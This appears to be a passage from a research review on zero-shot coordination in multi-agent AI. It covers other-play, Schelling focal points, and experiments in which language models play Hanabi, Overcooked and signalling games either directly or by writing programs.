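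Telling agents the conventions worked much better. Chirra and colleagues had language models write Hanabi programs, with or without a description of the basic H-group rules. When paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without the description and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The description did not help when Fable's programs were paired with the human-style bots, scoring 19.34 without it and 18.17 with it. Those bots learned from games in which players mix many strategies, so the basic rules describe their play only partly.

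Chirra and colleagues then trained IPPO agents by self-play with a high entropy bonus and an extra reward for choosing the same moves as one of these programs. Agents guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the best score across seeds and scored 21.75 with the human-style bots and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

### Focal points and shared labels

People who have never met still share a language, a culture and a sense of which options stand out. Thomas Schelling's focal points are options of this kind, which people choose because they expect others to notice them too. Suppose two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers, all worth the same, and one lever is red. If each person pulls the red lever with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, they match with probability

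$$0.6^2 + 9 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.38$$

compared with 0.1 if they ignore the colour.

Other-play rules out such choices by shuffling the levers' labels in every episode, so the agent cannot learn that people favour the red one. An other-play agent that pulls all ten levers equally often matches one of these people one time in ten, while an agent that always pulled the red lever would match six times in ten. Similarly, an agent trained to treat red and green as interchangeable has no reason to follow the human convention of stopping at a red traffic light.

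The problem in Hanabi is slightly different, because many human conventions do not depend on particular colours. One is the Good Touch Principle, by which players assume that every hinted card will eventually be played. Other-play does not suppress such conventions, but it gives agents no reason to adopt them, which is probably why agents that coordinate well with one another do badly with human-style partners.

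### Labels or structure in language models

Language models are trained on human writing, so they have learned the everyday meaning of labels that other-play discards. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested whether this helps the models coordinate. Some models chose each move directly, and others wrote a program for both players in advance.

In the game with the cat, the dog and the lamp, renaming "light on" and "light off" as "red light" and "blue light" does not affect the rewards, and neither does translating the whole game into German. A player who reasoned from the rewards alone would therefore act as before, but several models acted differently after these changes. With coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while the smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B did so less often. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the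 time, down from about 75%. It switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner could not learn from the lamp which animal it was.

In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest, 1.01, and a different lever had a "big red arrow". Either choice would work if everyone made it. Among models writing programs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose by reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

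Labels on actions and cards helped programs from different models coordinate when the order of the labels did not conflict with a better code. Two versions of a small card game show this. In each, the first player's action, A, B or C, can reveal which of two cards that player holds. A team that reads the signal correctly earns 10, and B is a safe choice worth 8. In the first version, two codes are equally good. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 together because nearly all of them followed alphabetical and numerical order, matching A with card 1 and C with card 2. A method that ignores labels would earn 8. In the second version, only the reverse code earns 10 every time. The alphabetical habit competed with that code, and programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe choice.

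#### Hiding the signals

A ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game separates labels from structure most clearly. In each round Alice sees which of two levers, red or blue, is correct, and she can send Bob a square or a circle instead of using the lamp. The other rules and rewards are unchanged, including the 0.5 for Bob if he declines to guess. Showing the lever every time earns a safe 50 over the ten rounds.

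In the version with permuted signals, Alice presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and each button sends one of two shapes. The pairing is random but stays fixed for the whole game. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so a habit such as "square means red" is useless, and the players have to build a code from the results of earlier rounds. Bob can decline to guess in the first round, learn what the shape meant and then guess correctly nine times, for a total of 90.5. If Bob guesses in the first round instead, the total is 100 or 80 with equal chance, or 90 on average. With the original signals, a pair that shares a code from the start can score 100 every time.

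| Pairing | Original signals | Permuted signals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast choosing moves, with a copy of itself | 95.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 choosing moves, with a copy of itself | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| A program playing both seats | 96.3 | 73.4 |
| Two programs written separately by one model | 76.2 | 54.8 |
| Programs written by different models | 25.5 | 51.2 |

With the original signals, programs from the same model scored far better together than programs from different models. Grok, Gemini and Claude each wrote programs that scored a perfect 100 with themselves, so those programs assumed a code from the first round. Different models assumed different codes, and the average of 25.5 for pairs from different models suggests that many programs kept using their code after it had failed. Permuting the signals removed this source of agreement and conflict, and both kinds of pair then scored about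 the same, close to the safe score of 50.

The programs had therefore coordinated largely through labels. Their average scores have standard errors of up to 14 points, so the rise from 25.5 to 51.2 is less certain than the overall pattern. Labels mattered much less when models chose their moves directly. These models lost 14 and 6 points when the signals were permuted but still scored well above 50, so they could work out a code during play.

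They also did fairly well in a game that applies other-play's relabelling at test time. Two players each pull one of five levers for ten rounds, and each sees the levers under a private random numbering. GPT-5.2 pulled the same lever as its copy in 7.2 rounds on average, and Grok did so in 6.1. Players who repeat a lever once they match on it, and otherwise choose at random between the two levers just pulled, would match in about 8.4 rounds.

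Longer reasoning did not reliably help. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often assumed a convention that its partner did not share. Claude Opus 5 did improve, from never removing the wall at low effort to removing it 74% of the time at high effort.

#### Newer models that can test their programs

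Chirra and colleagues got far better results a few weeks later, from newer models that could run and revise their programs for up to two hours. Each run started from a differently worded prompt and had no access to the others. In the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, GPT-6 Astra's programs had cross-play scores of 137 to 211, compared with −11 to 62 for other-play. Programs written by different companies' models also scored higher when paired with each other than the best earlier method did across its own seeds. In a version of Yokai where players must remember the cards they have seen, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 across runs, people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, and other-play agents scored 0 even with themselves.

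The models' instructions were part of the reason. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead of compatibility with independent partners, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, which shows that they were better at inventing private conventions as well as at avoiding them.

Shared training text could still give the programs common ground that ordinary reinforcement learners lack. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and none of the four main models could reconstruct a kitchen's layout exactly. The programs also worked together in two new kitchens, where IPPO agents scored 90 and 80 in self-play but only 31 and 36 across seeds. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement, but the models may share more general habits, such as which cook should take which job. Scrambling the labels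 in these kitchens, as Hayler and colleagues did with the buttons, would show how much of the agreement depends on the labels.
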